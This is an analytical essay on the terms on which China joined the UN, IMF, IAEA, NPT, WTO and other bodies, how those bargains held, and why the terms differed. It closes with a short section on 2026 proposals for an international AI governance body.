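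It is less convincing for the rules on state firms and prices, and Qin herself accepts the need for China's market-economy commitments. Mavroidis and Sapir argue that the GATT had dealt with small socialist economies and large trading nations before, but never with a country that was both large and socialist. Its rules assumed that a government would not use its control of companies to undo the effect of a tariff cut. Poland's and Hungary's GATT accession protocols also contained special rules, but their trade was too small for this to matter much to other members. Members had a reasonable concern about China, even though they failed to write it down.

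China also avoided some obligations that were common among new members. The ten former planned economies that joined before China all promised to keep the WTO informed about their privatization programs, but China's protocol doesn't mention privatization. Fourteen of the other 15 entrants agreed to join the WTO's agreement on government purchasing or to start negotiating entry. China said it intended to join but set no date for starting talks.

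In *The New WTO Law of Market Economy Status for China* (2018), the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz goes further and argues that section 15 itself gave China better treatment than other members receive. If Chinese producers show that market conditions prevail in their industry, the importing country "shall use Chinese prices or costs". Charnovitz reads this as an international standard that a WTO panel can enforce, even against a government whose own law defines a market economy differently. He admits that the argument is "not free from doubt".

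The guarantee seems worth less than he suggests. Nobody defined "market economy conditions", producers have to prove that those conditions exist, and exporters in most other countries don't need a guarantee because importing countries use their home prices anyway. But section 15 did improve on China's position outside the WTO, where it had no enforceable right to have its own prices used and no date on which that might change.

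VOA's *China Will Join WTO* (2001) reports that China's chief negotiator, Long Yongtu, said he was very pleased with the result, though he had little choice but to say so that day.

### Why China accepted

The simplest explanation is that China wanted secure access to foreign markets. Lai reports that about 90 percent of its trade was with WTO members. Textiles made up 23 percent of its exports in 1998 and faced quotas in many countries. As a member, China would benefit from the end of those quotas and could take disputes to the WTO's panels, where Venezuela and India had both won cases against the United States. The timing also fits, since China's exports stopped growing quickly after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and foreign investment in the first ten months of 1999 was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier.

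But China was already exporting a great deal without membership. American imports from China rose from $51.5 billion in 1996 to $100.1 billion in 2000. So, except in textiles, where quotas limited its sales, membership did more to secure China's existing market access than to bring it new customers.

The yearly decision in Washington was the clearest threat to that security. Congress had not ended China's normal trade status, but exporters and investors had to consider that it might. For example, a 5 percent chance each year would mean about a 40 percent chance of losing the status at least once in ten years. This risk made it less safe to invest in a factory built to supply American shops, which helps explain why Beijing was willing to concede so much to the United States in particular. It doesn't fully explain why China wanted to join the WTO, because Congress could have made the status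 permanent without Chinese membership, though there was little prospect of that.

Beijing also expected the terms of entry to get worse. Zhu reportedly told Jiang in November 1999 that if China did not get in within a year, it would have to make many more concessions. A new round of trade negotiations was about to begin, and as a non-member China would have had no vote on the resulting rules.

The third explanation is domestic politics. Zhu had been trying to make state-owned companies compete or close, but the companies and the ministries behind them resisted. At first he showed little interest in the WTO because he thought foreign competition would put too much pressure on the companies while he was reforming them. According to Fewsmith, he later concluded that the pressure would help. If China promised other governments that it would open a market, a ministry that wanted to keep that market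 closed would have to argue for breaking a treaty.

Cao Jianming, a legal scholar who prepared a cost-benefit analysis for the leadership in October 1999, made a similar case. Some officials wanted to wait until the car, telecommunications and electronics industries were stronger. Cao answered that protection kept them weak. He pointed out that Chinese television makers had lost most of their home market when it first opened to foreign brands, but won it back within a few years.

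Some evidence from the negotiations supports this explanation. Six ministries complained that nobody had consulted them about the April concessions, although people Fewsmith interviewed later disputed this. The Ministry of Information Industry had been trying to force foreign investors out of telecommunications since 1998, and China reportedly made concessions on the issue in November after Zhu joined the talks. Lai thinks Zhu's intervention may have been a factor. But Zhu's government defended the fertilizer monopoly to the end, so it did not welcome foreign pressure in every industry. Much of what outsiders know about these debates comes from anonymous interviews and newspaper reports, and reformers had an interest in claiming they had wanted the concessions all along.

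Domestic reform can explain why China agreed to open its own markets, and perhaps why it accepted the rules on state firms, but not why it accepted special treatment of its exports. Letting other countries calculate dumping from a third country's prices gave Zhu no leverage over inefficient steel mills, and a cap on shirt exports hurt one of China's most competitive industries. In April 1999 China refused Clinton's demand for more protection of this kind, but it accepted a version of it in November, most likely because the Americans would not sign without it.

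## Did the bargains hold once China was inside?

Whether these bargains held depends on which promises count. China could keep the terms it signed and still disappoint the governments that let it in, which had often hoped for more than they wrote down. Those governments had also made promises they could break. Most of the evidence comes from the WTO, because China promised far more there than anywhere else.

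### Tariffs, trading rights and lost cases

China cut its tariffs on schedule and then cut them further. The average tariff fell from 15.3 percent in 2001 to 9.9 percent in 2005 and 7.5 percent in 2020, according to Gao, Raess and Zeng's *Setting the Stage* (2023), which presents Chinese views of the country's membership. By January 2005, China had also removed import quotas, licenses and bidding requirements on 424 products. In July 2004, five months before its deadline, it replaced government approval of trading companies with registration. About 35,000 companies could trade abroad before accession, and 531,000 did so in 2020.

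China's record on disclosure is weaker. WTO members must report their subsidies, and Gao and colleagues list China's reports as evidence of good faith. But China didn't submit its first report until April 2006, more than four years after joining, and that report covered only the central government. China reported no local subsidies until July 2016, when it listed 100 programs covering 14 years. Three years later it listed 420 local programs covering two years, so the earlier list was probably far from complete.

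Members also took China to the WTO's panels, and China lost most of the big cases.

| Dispute | What the complaint was about | Ruling | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Export taxes and quotas on bauxite, magnesium, zinc and others | 2012 | Removed them by January 2013 |
| Card payments | Rules favoring UnionPay, the domestic network | 2012 | Licensed its first American competitor in 2020 |
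| Rare earths | Export taxes and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum | 2014 | Removed them by May 2015 |
| Grain | Excessive support for wheat and rice; opaque import quotas | 2019 | Said it had complied, which the United States disputed |

China has generally changed its measures after a final ruling against it. But under WTO rules, a member that loses owes nothing for the years its measure was in force. The raw-materials complaint began in June 2009, and Chinese factories had another three and a half years of inputs kept cheap by export taxes that the accession protocol forbade. China was also slow to apply one ruling to similar cases. The WTO's Appellate Body held in January 2012 that China could not defend such taxes on environmental grounds. But China kept its rare-earth taxes until 2015, and in July 2016 the United States complained about export taxes on nine more materials.

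In April 2025, two days after the United States announced steep new tariffs, China restricted rare earth exports again, this time by requiring licenses for seven of the elements on national security grounds. Such licenses are much harder to challenge than a tax that the protocol bans outright, because WTO rules contain a broad security exception.

Some measures are hard to judge against WTO rules. In May 2020, shortly after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put duties of about 80 percent on Australian barley, officially because of dumping and subsidies. It dropped them in August 2023, after Australia had suspended its WTO case, so Australia regained the market without a ruling on whether the duties had been legal.

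### What the founders expected but did not write down

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) must report to Congress every year on China's compliance. The latest edition, the *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), has separate headings for "Compliance with WTO Rules" and "Adoption of Market-Oriented Principles". It lists concerns including state-owned enterprises, excess capacity and the translation of trade laws, a duty Qin had predicted China would break.

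The heaviest American criticism falls under the second heading. Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, said when presenting the previous edition that after 23 years China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach to the economy and trade" (USTR (2025)). In October 2026 a senior American trade official accused Beijing of targeting entire industries for global dominance, according to The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026). American officials have also conceded that the harm they complain of comes mostly from the daily workings of this system and much less from breaches of existing rules.

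The Chinese government replies that it has kept its commitments. *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026), an opinion article in the state-owned *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese trade specialist who says China has "fully and even exceedingly" met them. China's Ministry of Commerce has published its own yearly report on American compliance since 2023. In the 2025 edition, it accuses the United States of "trade bullying" and double standards on industrial policy.

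The two sides are partly talking about different things. Tariffs are a fair test of China's written promises, and China passes it, but they are a poor measure of whether the state still steers the economy. On 1 June 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reported that Chinese companies received the most industrial subsidies, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM urges OECD to avoid politicizing research reports* (2026). China's commerce ministry answered that the country's subsidies "strictly comply" with WTO rules and that the OECD had ignored its companies' scale and efficiency. Both could be right, because the WTO bans only subsidies tied to exports or to the use of local goods, and members can act against other subsidies only if they cause harm.

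Mavroidis and Sapir explain the gap by calling the WTO agreements an incomplete contract. The drafters, mostly American and British, shared a "liberal understanding" of law and the economy. They assumed that courts would enforce contracts and property rights, that governments would not undo a tariff cut by favoring domestic firms, and that investment would become freer. They wrote none of these assumptions into the treaties, but the omission mattered little while the socialist members were small traders. Japan was larger, but it joined the OECD soon after entering the GATT and brought its regulations closer to Western ones. China has been unwilling to change its system in the same way.

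Suppose a Chinese state-owned mill sells steel worth 100 to a pipe maker for 80. The pipe maker gains 20, but WTO rules count this as a subsidy only if the mill is a "public body". The United States argued that majority state ownership was enough. In 2011 the Appellate Body disagreed and required evidence that the firm had or exercised governmental authority. Investigators therefore have to prove a Chinese company's ties to the state using documents that are mostly in China.

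Members were clearly not entitled to expect more from China on politics. President Clinton said in March 2000 that China was agreeing to import "one of democracy's most cherished values: economic freedom", but no Chinese negotiator had promised democracy. China had also told the working party that its aim was a "socialist market economy". Members have a better case on state firms, because China did promise to stay out of those firms' commercial decisions. Mavroidis and Sapir think that stricter enforcement of the protocol would deal with some of the complaints, and they want members to write the rest of the liberal understanding into the treaties. They reject both the American demand that China change its system and the economist Dani Rodrik's view that the WTO should make room for that system. Their proposal would need China's agreement, which China now has little reason to give.

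### The clause that half expired

Under section 15(a)(i) of the accession protocol, the dumping clause, importing countries had to use Chinese prices if the producers could show that market conditions prevailed in their industry. Under (a)(ii), importing countries could use another method if the producers could not show this. The protocol ended (a)(ii) "15 years after the date of accession", on 11 December 2016, and kept the rest. It did not specify how importing countries should then treat producers that still could not show market conditions.

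China argued that the permission had expired, so importing countries had to use Chinese prices as they would any other country's. The United States and the European Union replied that the opening sentence of section 15(a), which had not expired, still allowed either method. They also argued that the ordinary rules had never required them to accept prices distorted by a government. Some lawyers argued that importing countries could still reject Chinese prices but now had to prove the distortion themselves.

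None of these readings fits the text well. China's reading makes it odd that the drafters set one subparagraph to expire but kept the sentence that introduced it. Under the American reading, China had waited 15 years for a change that made almost no difference. The Appellate Body had said in 2011 that section 15(a) would expire in 2016, but only in passing, in a case about another issue. The stakes were large because using a third country's prices can raise a small anti-dumping duty enough to end the trade.

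China filed complaints against the United States and the European Union on 12 December 2016, the day after the expiry, and pursued the European one. A year later the EU changed its law to stop listing countries as non-market economies and to let investigators disregard prices and costs in any country where the state caused "significant distortions". On the same day it published a long report describing such distortions in China.

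The panel reportedly sided with the EU in a confidential draft in spring 2019, and China asked it to suspend work that May. Under WTO rules, a panel's authority lapses after a 12-month suspension, and this panel's lapsed in June 2020 without a published ruling. China avoided a public defeat, the EU kept its new method, and the legal question is still open.

By contrast, the protocol ended all of section 16, the special safeguard, after 12 years, which left no text to argue about. Gao and colleagues record that it expired on 11 December 2013. Negotiators may have left section 15 vague so that each side could call it a success at home, but this only postponed the argument until relations were worse. A temporary term needs to state which rule replaces it and who decides if the parties disagree.

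### Did the other members keep their side?

The bargains mostly held for about 15 years. China's exports rose almost tenfold between 2001 and 2020, and the United States used the special safeguard only once, to impose duties on tires in 2009. China challenged those duties and lost.

In 2018 the United States put extra tariffs on Chinese goods, saying that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology. A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in September 2020, and Washington called the organization "completely inadequate" for dealing with Beijing (Space War, *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations*, 2020). The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington was blocking new judges, so the ruling never took effect. The United States has now blocked the selection of new judges 100 times (Law360, *US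 Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). One of its grievances is the 2011 decision on public bodies.

More tariffs followed. MOFCOM (2026) lists emergency tariffs of 10 percent and 34 percent that the United States imposed on Chinese goods in early 2025 and replaced in February 2026 with a surcharge on all its trading partners. According to MOFCOM, the United States added 12.5 percent to tariffs on Chinese goods later in 2026 over forced labor. The permanent normal trade status that China had bargained hard for did not protect its exporters from any of these tariffs.

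China has kept using the panels. On 30 January 2026 it won a case against American clean-energy tax credits, and the panel rejected the American argument that the measures protected public morals (MOFCOM (2026)). The United States responded that existing rules are "inadequate" to deal with Chinese excess capacity (USTR (2026)). But China has also retaliated without waiting for a ruling. In 2018 it answered American steel and aluminum tariffs with tariffs of its own, and a panel found in 2023 that China's tariffs also broke the rules.

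Outside trade, Japan has been slow to clear the chemical weapons its army left in China. The original deadline was 2007, but members have extended it several times, and the current target is 2027.

### Pakistan's reactors and the missing plutonium reports

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, the members exempted its existing contracts, including one for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. China later said that an older agreement with Pakistan also covered a third and a fourth. American officials said in 2010 that this seemed to go beyond what members had accepted when China joined. The third and fourth reactors began supplying power in 2016 and 2017. China also built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022, and construction of a fifth reactor at Chashma began in December 2024.

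All these reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so China has complied with the Zangger Committee's looser rule. It has very probably broken the Nuclear Suppliers Group's stricter requirement of full-scope safeguards. A contract signed before May 2004 could in principle have covered six reactors, but neither government has published such a contract. The group has no penalties and acts by consensus, and China is now a member. The exemption the group gave India in 2008 also made American objections easier to dismiss.

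China stopped its plutonium reporting more quietly. In 1997 it and eight other countries agreed to publish their civilian plutonium stocks every year. In its last declaration, China reported 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. The promise was voluntary, so stopping broke no treaty. But China has since been building fast reactors and reprocessing plants that could give it much more plutonium, some of it potentially suitable for weapons. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads by mid-2024, roughly three times its estimate for 2020. The NPT does not cap the arsenals of nuclear-weapon states, but growth at this rate is hard to reconcile with their promise to pursue disarmament.

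### A disputed explosion at Lop Nor

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). He alleged that China had hidden the explosion by "decoupling", or setting off a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. No other government had confirmed the claim by 17 February (PISM, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, 2026).

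China called the charge "groundless" (Osugi 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, pointed out that the test-ban treaty's monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, then gave more detail, citing a magnitude 2.75 signal from a station in Kazakhstan that he said matched neither mining nor an earthquake, Arise TV reports. He called it "a singular explosion". The treaty's preparatory organization had instead found two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO (2026)). It placed them about 60 kilometers apart, although events this small are hard to locate. Its network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. Both events were far below that, so the organization could not determine their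 cause from these data alone.

A rough calculation shows why the signal settles so little. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT. In an American experiment in 1966, a cavity weakened the seismic signal about 70-fold. With that much muffling, a blast of nearly 400 tons could produce the same magnitude. The data therefore fit a sizable hidden test, a tiny one or a natural event. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test that day, but a well-hidden one might not leave any.

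The allegation is therefore unproven. The United States may have better evidence that it has not released. It also had reasons to make the charge when it did. President Trump had called in October 2025 for American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired the day before DiNanno spoke. If the charge is true, China broke its own moratorium and went against the purpose of a treaty it had signed.

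An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty still needs nine ratifications, including those of China and the United States, before it takes effect.

### Rewriting the rules or defending a position?

In trade and nuclear affairs, China has mostly defended rules that suit it. When the WTO's Appellate Body stopped working, China joined the European Union and others in 2020 in setting up a substitute system for appeals in disputes among themselves. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has resisted India's admission since 2016, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. This position is close to the group's guidelines, but it also protects Pakistan, and China showed much less concern for those guidelines when it sold Pakistan reactors.

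At the IAEA, China has tried to use the rules against other states. Since 2021 it has argued that the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines exploits a gap in safeguards, because inspectors cannot follow the fuel at sea in the usual way. China got the subject onto the Board of Governors' agenda but did not get the special committee it wanted. Australia has no nuclear weapons and must accept full-scope safeguards, so China was demanding strict enforcement of an obligation it does not have.

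Human rights is the area where China has gone furthest toward rewriting norms. In March 2018 the UN Human Rights Council adopted China's resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions. The resolution created no binding duty, but critics said it favored dialogue between governments over scrutiny of abuses. China's more consequential success was a defensive one in October 2022, when the council voted 19 to 17 against even debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang.

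China has also helped to write new trade rules. It was an early sponsor of an agreement to make foreign investment easier, which more than 120 WTO members supported by 2024. At that year's ministerial meeting, India blocked the agreement from becoming part of the WTO's rules, using the consensus requirement that once let any member delay China's entry.

China made a partial concession on developing-country treatment. In September 2025 it pledged to stop seeking special treatment in current and future WTO negotiations, but it still calls itself a developing country and keeps its existing rights. Its terms of entry had already limited those rights, so China gave up little at the time. The pledge could matter more if members ever agree on new limits for industrial subsidies, because China would have to accept them without the exemptions that developing countries usually get.

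## Why were the terms so different from case to case?

China conceded very little to get its UN seat in 1971 and a great deal to join the WTO 30 years later, when it was far richer and stronger. Its growing strength should have improved the terms, so strength alone can't explain the difference. The table compares nine bargains, one of which failed.

| Institution | Way in | Who could refuse | China's main demand | China's main concession | Outside option at the time |
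|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1971 | Replacing the ROC in an existing seat | A large enough bloc of voting members | Expulsion of the ROC | Little beyond its dues | Good: more governments were recognizing Beijing anyway |
| IMF and World Bank, 1980 | Replacing the ROC | The executive boards | Taiwan's removal | Economic data and part of the gold | Weak: other loans, without the Bank's cheap credit and advice |
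| IAEA, 1984 | Approval by the board and conference | A majority in either | A lasting board seat without compulsory inspection | Inspection of plants it chose, from 1989 | Good: it had managed alone for 26 years |
| NPT, 1992 | Acceding to an open treaty | Nobody | None possible | Promises on exports and disarmament | Staying out, at a rising diplomatic cost |
| Test-ban treaty, signed 1996 | Negotiating the text, then signing | Nobody could refuse its signature | A higher vote for inspections | An end to testing | Testing alone, against wide protest |
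| Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified 1997 | Negotiating the text, then ratifying | Nobody | Japan's removal of its old weapons | Short-notice inspections | Weak: trade limits and no treaty claim on Japan |
| WTO, 2001 | Negotiating individual terms | In practice, any member | Secure access to the American market | Wide market opening and special rules against its exports | Weak: access that Congress reviewed every year |
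| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | Consensus | Any participant | Exemption for old contracts | Full-scope safeguards on new sales | Good: exporting under the Zangger Committee's looser rule |
| Missile regime, refused 2004 | Consensus | Any participant | A seat | Export promises and a control list, already given | Fair: following the list without a vote |

The last column is the most debatable, because outsiders can only guess how China's leaders rated their alternatives. Nine cases are also too few to prove an explanation, but even a single case can show where one fails.

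### The way in

The legal form of entry explains the cases at either extreme. Members of the UN and the NPT had no chance to set terms for China, while every WTO member did.

An institution's form poorly explains the difference between the two export-control groups. Both admit members by consensus, but in 2004 one accepted China and the other did not. Terms also vary widely among countries that enter by the same route. Davis and Pratt (2020) mention in *The forces of attraction* that Afghanistan joined the WTO after moderate reforms, while policy reviews still held up Iran's accession.

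The form of entry can depend on bargaining power. When Beijing asked to resume China's old place in the GATT, the members were strong enough to insist on a procedure that let them set conditions. So the form of entry determines whether members can set conditions for an entrant, but it is a much weaker guide to how demanding those conditions will be.

### What each side needed

China's need for what existing members could offer fits the terms it accepted at the WTO, but not those at the IMF and World Bank or in the test ban treaty. Chinese exporters depended on markets that other governments could close, and China made large concessions to the WTO's members to secure access. In 1980 China also needed foreign capital and advice, yet the IMF and World Bank asked for little more than information. The test ban fits even less well, because China gave up nuclear testing for a treaty that offered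 it almost nothing material.

Some concessions may also have helped the countries that made them. Allee and Scalera (2012) argue in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* that countries gain more from WTO membership when entry forces them to change more. Some countries joined within days without opening their markets at all, while others negotiated for over a decade and had to liberalize a great deal. If Allee and Scalera are right, some of China's tariff cuts contributed to its later gains, but the special rules against its exports did not.

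The IAEA gave China easy terms because its members badly wanted the last nuclear power still outside to join. The need for China's membership also explains why the United States gave way on the inspection vote in the test-ban talks. In the trade system, that need seems to have had the opposite effect, which Krzysztof Pelc's research helps to explain.

Pelc's *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* found that the more valuable an entrant's market was to existing members, the more it had to open. Pelc examined the terms of 18 recent entrants across about 5,000 customs categories, controlling for each country's characteristics and its existing protection on each product.

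In an ordinary round of trade talks, a country with a valuable market can demand tariff cuts from others in return for access to it. An entrant can't, because the members offer it only the rights they already give one another. Their exporters still press for as much access to its market as they can get, so members demand more concessions from an entrant with a large market.

Pelc also found that middle-income countries end up with the harshest terms, because members go easier on the poorest countries and the richest have the expertise to bargain well. Both findings suggest that China, which in 2001 was a lower-middle-income country with an enormous market, would face harsh terms.

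The findings fit some of China's terms better than others. Pressure from foreign exporters can explain why China had to cut tariffs and admit foreign insurers. It can't explain the dumping rules or the textile safeguard, which protected producers in the importing countries. China's own success as an exporter is the more likely reason for those. Pelc also finds that democracies resist adjustment in key industries more than other governments do, yet China kept its fertilizer monopoly and high tariff ceilings on cereals. That finding is an average over 18 countries, so it need not hold for China.

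The members' need for China also doesn't explain the missile regime well. Members badly wanted China's restraint, but they could get some of that through sanctions. Their need leads to easier terms for China only if they need China itself to take part.

### Who could afford to wait

Beijing could wait for its UN seat because it was gaining votes. It could also wait to join the IAEA, and did so when it wanted foreign technology. Delay in the WTO talks hurt China because it was losing trade and its leaders expected the terms of entry to get tougher.

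This explanation does little to explain China's terms in the NPT. China stayed outside the treaty for more than two decades, then joined on exactly the terms it could have had at the start.

A government can also misjudge how much it will lose by waiting. In 1998, officials in the Clinton White House proposed backing China's entry to the missile regime. Beijing was in no hurry, and by the time it applied, the United States was opposed. No one can know whether the other members would have accepted the 1998 proposal, but China's chances were probably better then.

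### Political alignment

None of the four explanations accounts for why the World Bank demanded so little of China in 1980 and the WTO so much in 2001. China needed what both institutions offered, and members of both could have turned China down. Christina Davis's work suggests that China's relations with the leading members made the difference.

Davis and Pratt assembled data on 231 economic organizations between 1949 and 2014. They left out organizations that any state can join automatically, and regional organizations outside a state's own region. They asked whether a state was more likely to belong to an organization if it had military alliances with the members, allowing for its trade with them, its income and several other factors.

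A state was more likely to belong to an organization when more of the members were its allies. A typical increase in that share (one standard deviation) raised the probability of membership from about 35 percent to 41 percent. An alliance with the organization's largest economy raised it by 12 percentage points. Alliances mattered both when states founded an organization and when it later admitted new members. Political alignment was the better explanation for an estimated 44 percent of decisions, and economic ties for the rest.

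Members may treat allies and rivals differently for two reasons. Trade makes countries richer and so stronger, which members welcome in an ally and fear in a rival. Members can also trade membership for political support. In either case, they may accept an entrant that does little for the organization's stated purpose. For example, the United States urged the GATT to admit Japan without requiring it to remove substantial trade barriers.

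The same logic could explain why members make heavy demands on a rival before it enters. Davis and Wilf argue that members lose trade by excluding a rival but can still use trade as a threat against it. The rival has more to gain from joining than a friend does, because the rules would protect it from that threat. This describes China's position in the 1990s quite closely. Davis (2025) also finds, in *Who Joins the Club?*, that organizations rarely expel anyone, even when members regret having admitted them, so members have good reason to make their demands early.

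Alignment between the United States and China could explain the World Bank terms. The United States had just recognized China, and both saw the Soviet Union as a threat. By the late 1990s, the Soviet Union was gone and Congress was debating China's human rights record every year.

But China's economy had changed along with its politics. In 1980 China had few exports for other countries to fear and little purchasing power to attract foreign companies, so Pelc's theory would also predict lower demands. One comparison can't separate the effects of politics and economics. Japan's experience suggests that both matter. Although Japan was an American ally, several GATT members, including Britain and France, at first refused to apply the agreement to it because they feared its exports.

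Like Davis and Wilf's earlier study, the statistical work can't prove causation, and it covers only economic bodies. It also measures who gets in, not the terms they get. *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, Allison Carnegie's review of Davis's book on the subject, points to a tension that leading states may feel between keeping rivals out for security reasons and letting them in. The WTO's members made China wait but eventually let it in.

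### Invest, hold up or accept

Scott Kastner, Margaret Pearson and Chad Rector combine two of the factors above, China's alternatives and the members' need for it, to predict how China will behave toward an institution. Kastner and colleagues expect three patterns:

- If its outside options are poor, China will invest, meaning that it will put effort and resources into making the institution work.
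- If its outside options are good and the others can manage without it, China will accept what exists and leave the work to them.
- If its outside options are good and the others can't manage without it, China will hold up the institution by withholding support until it gets concessions.

The book *China's Strategic Multilateralism* adds that the established powers' outside options matter. It applies the theory to four areas. China moved from accepting existing arrangements to investing in Central Asian security, from accepting to holding up in global finance, and from holding up to investing in climate negotiations. On nuclear proliferation, it mostly accepted existing arrangements but invested in the North Korean problem.

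The test-ban talks are the clearest case of hold-up in the table. The treaty was worth much less without China, and China could keep testing for a while. It used this position to win a change to the inspection vote. At the UN, Beijing refused to sit beside Taipei's delegates, and many governments thought the organization needed Beijing more than it needed Taipei. China's decision to join the NPT fits "accept" in the table.

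The theory is less useful for the WTO. China's alternatives were weak, so it should have been willing to invest, and in a sense it was. But the theory concerns how much a country contributes to an institution. It doesn't predict that the members will demand more from a large entrant, which Pelc explains better. There is also some risk of inferring the categories from the outcome. If China holds out and wins, it is easy to say afterward that its outside option must have been good.

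### Bodies China declined

China has declined to join some bodies, including the International Criminal Court and the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The table includes only those it joined, signed up to or tried to enter, so a reader who looked at the table alone might wrongly conclude that China always joins in the end and that only the terms are uncertain.

China actively helped design the International Criminal Court. Wang Guangya, who led its delegation at the Rome conference in 1998, called such a court a "long-cherished ideal" in his *General Statement at the UN Conference of Plenipotentiary*. At the end of the conference, 120 states voted for the founding statute and seven, including the United States, voted against it. The ballot was anonymous, but *The Icc and Non-party States* lists China among the seven.

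China voted against the statute because the text had not met its fundamental concerns, according to a policy brief from FICHL, a forum for research on international criminal law. One concern was that the court could try citizens of countries that had not joined. China has since repeated this objection to the court's members, quoting the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. On another occasion, China used the same rule to argue that the court cannot strip the leaders of non-member states of their immunity.

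China would have given up a lot by joining the International Criminal Court. The Rome Statute allows no reservations, so China could not have exempted its soldiers or a particular region. The court would have gained authority over grave crimes committed anywhere in China after it joined, including any by officials in Tibet or Xinjiang. In return, China would have gained a vote in electing the court's judges and prosecutor.

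As a non-member, China has little to fear from the International Criminal Court over crimes committed at home. The court could normally prosecute a crime committed entirely within China only if the Security Council referred it, and China can veto that. So the Security Council seat China gained in 1971 made staying out of the court a much better option in 1998. The court can still charge Chinese citizens with crimes committed in member countries, which is why China keeps objecting, but joining would not remove that risk.

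China's choice was simpler with the landmine treaty, which opened for signature in December 1997. Members must give up anti-personnel mines altogether, destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they cannot make reservations. China had one of the world's largest stockpiles and said it needed mines to defend its long land borders. Joining offered it little in exchange, since a country that keeps its mines still benefits when its neighbors destroy theirs. China stayed out and accepted a separate protocol that restricts the use of mines without banning them.

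These refusals make the legal form of entry look less important. The landmine treaty, the court's statute and the NPT were all open to China on fixed terms. China joined the NPT, which let it keep its nuclear weapons, and stayed out of the two that would have restricted its army or exposed its officials to trial. It probably also mattered that the United States, Russia and India are outside both, so China's absence attracts less blame than a refusal to sign the test ban would have.

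China seems to object most to outside authority over its armed forces and the people who run the state. It accepted short-notice chemical inspections and WTO rulings, but inspectors must let it protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, and a WTO panel can't imprison an official.

Some refusals were temporary, and these are useful because the institution stayed much the same while China changed its mind. China turned down the IMF in 1974 and joined in 1980, when it wanted capital. Other countries have made similar reversals. Davis and Wilf recount that Mexico's president broke off nearly finished GATT talks in 1979 to show independence from the United States, and that Mexico joined seven years later.

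Two refusals don't fully correct the bias, because both are famous. A proper test would need a list of every body China could have joined and the date it first had the chance.

### Was China simply weaker then?

Most of this record comes from 1971 to 2001, when China was much weaker than it is now. It may have accepted poor terms because it had no choice. If so, its behavior then would be a bad guide to what it would accept today.

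Boston University's *Book Launch* summarizes evidence for this view from Gregory Chin and Kevin Gallagher's study of China's relations with the IMF and World Bank up to 2025. They call China a "rule-taker" for its first two decades as a member, then a "rule-shaker" inside both institutions and finally a "rule-maker" outside them. Davis cites the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, as an example of a parallel institution. Wang and Sampson (2021), in *China's approach to global economic governance*, expect China to keep combining cooperation in existing bodies with bilateral and regional alternatives.

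But weakness does not explain the pattern in the table. China was poorest in 1971, when it refused every compromise on the UN seat, and much stronger in 2001, when it accepted the worst terms of all. Mao's government did sometimes accept unpleasant limits on its autonomy, most notably to get help against much more powerful adversaries (Brookings 2016). When China was weak, it gave way if it badly needed something, but it did not need the UN seat that badly.

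Greater strength has not pushed China in one direction since then either. In Kastner, Pearson and Rector's cases, China moved toward hold-up in finance and away from it on climate, both while it was growing. In a later article, *China and Global Governance* (2020), they conclude that China is neither simply "revisionist" nor simply satisfied with the existing order. Columbia SIPA's *Sino-centric Multilateralism* likewise finds that China is building deep relationships around the world without replacing the United States in the international system.

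The objection is strongest on how much China would concede. China is a much larger trader now and can found its own bank when it dislikes the old ones, so it is unlikely to accept a clause like the one on dumping again. The record is a better guide to what China refuses. In 1949, when the People's Republic was poor and newly founded, it demanded Taipei's removal from the UN, and it still opposes a separate seat for Taiwan there. It has also kept foreign courts from trying its officials and foreign inspectors from examining its nuclear weapons, and greater strength gives it no reason to change either policy.

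## Which AI body might China be asked to join?

As of December 2026, the United States has not founded an international AI body with treaty powers, so China has no such body to join yet. Executives of the leading AI companies proposed several versions during the year but disagreed about whether China should be included. Governments have set up some looser groups, and China has started its own organization.

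### What the companies proposed

The proposal most favorable to China came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane said OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He thought it could resemble the IAEA, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. Governments could build it by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes.

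The comparison with the IAEA doesn't fit a network of linked institutes very well. The institutes could compare test results, but unlike the IAEA's inspectors, they would have no right to examine anything in China or California unless governments gave them one. The comparison also leaves unclear how much China would have to accept, since China joined the IAEA without admitting any inspectors.

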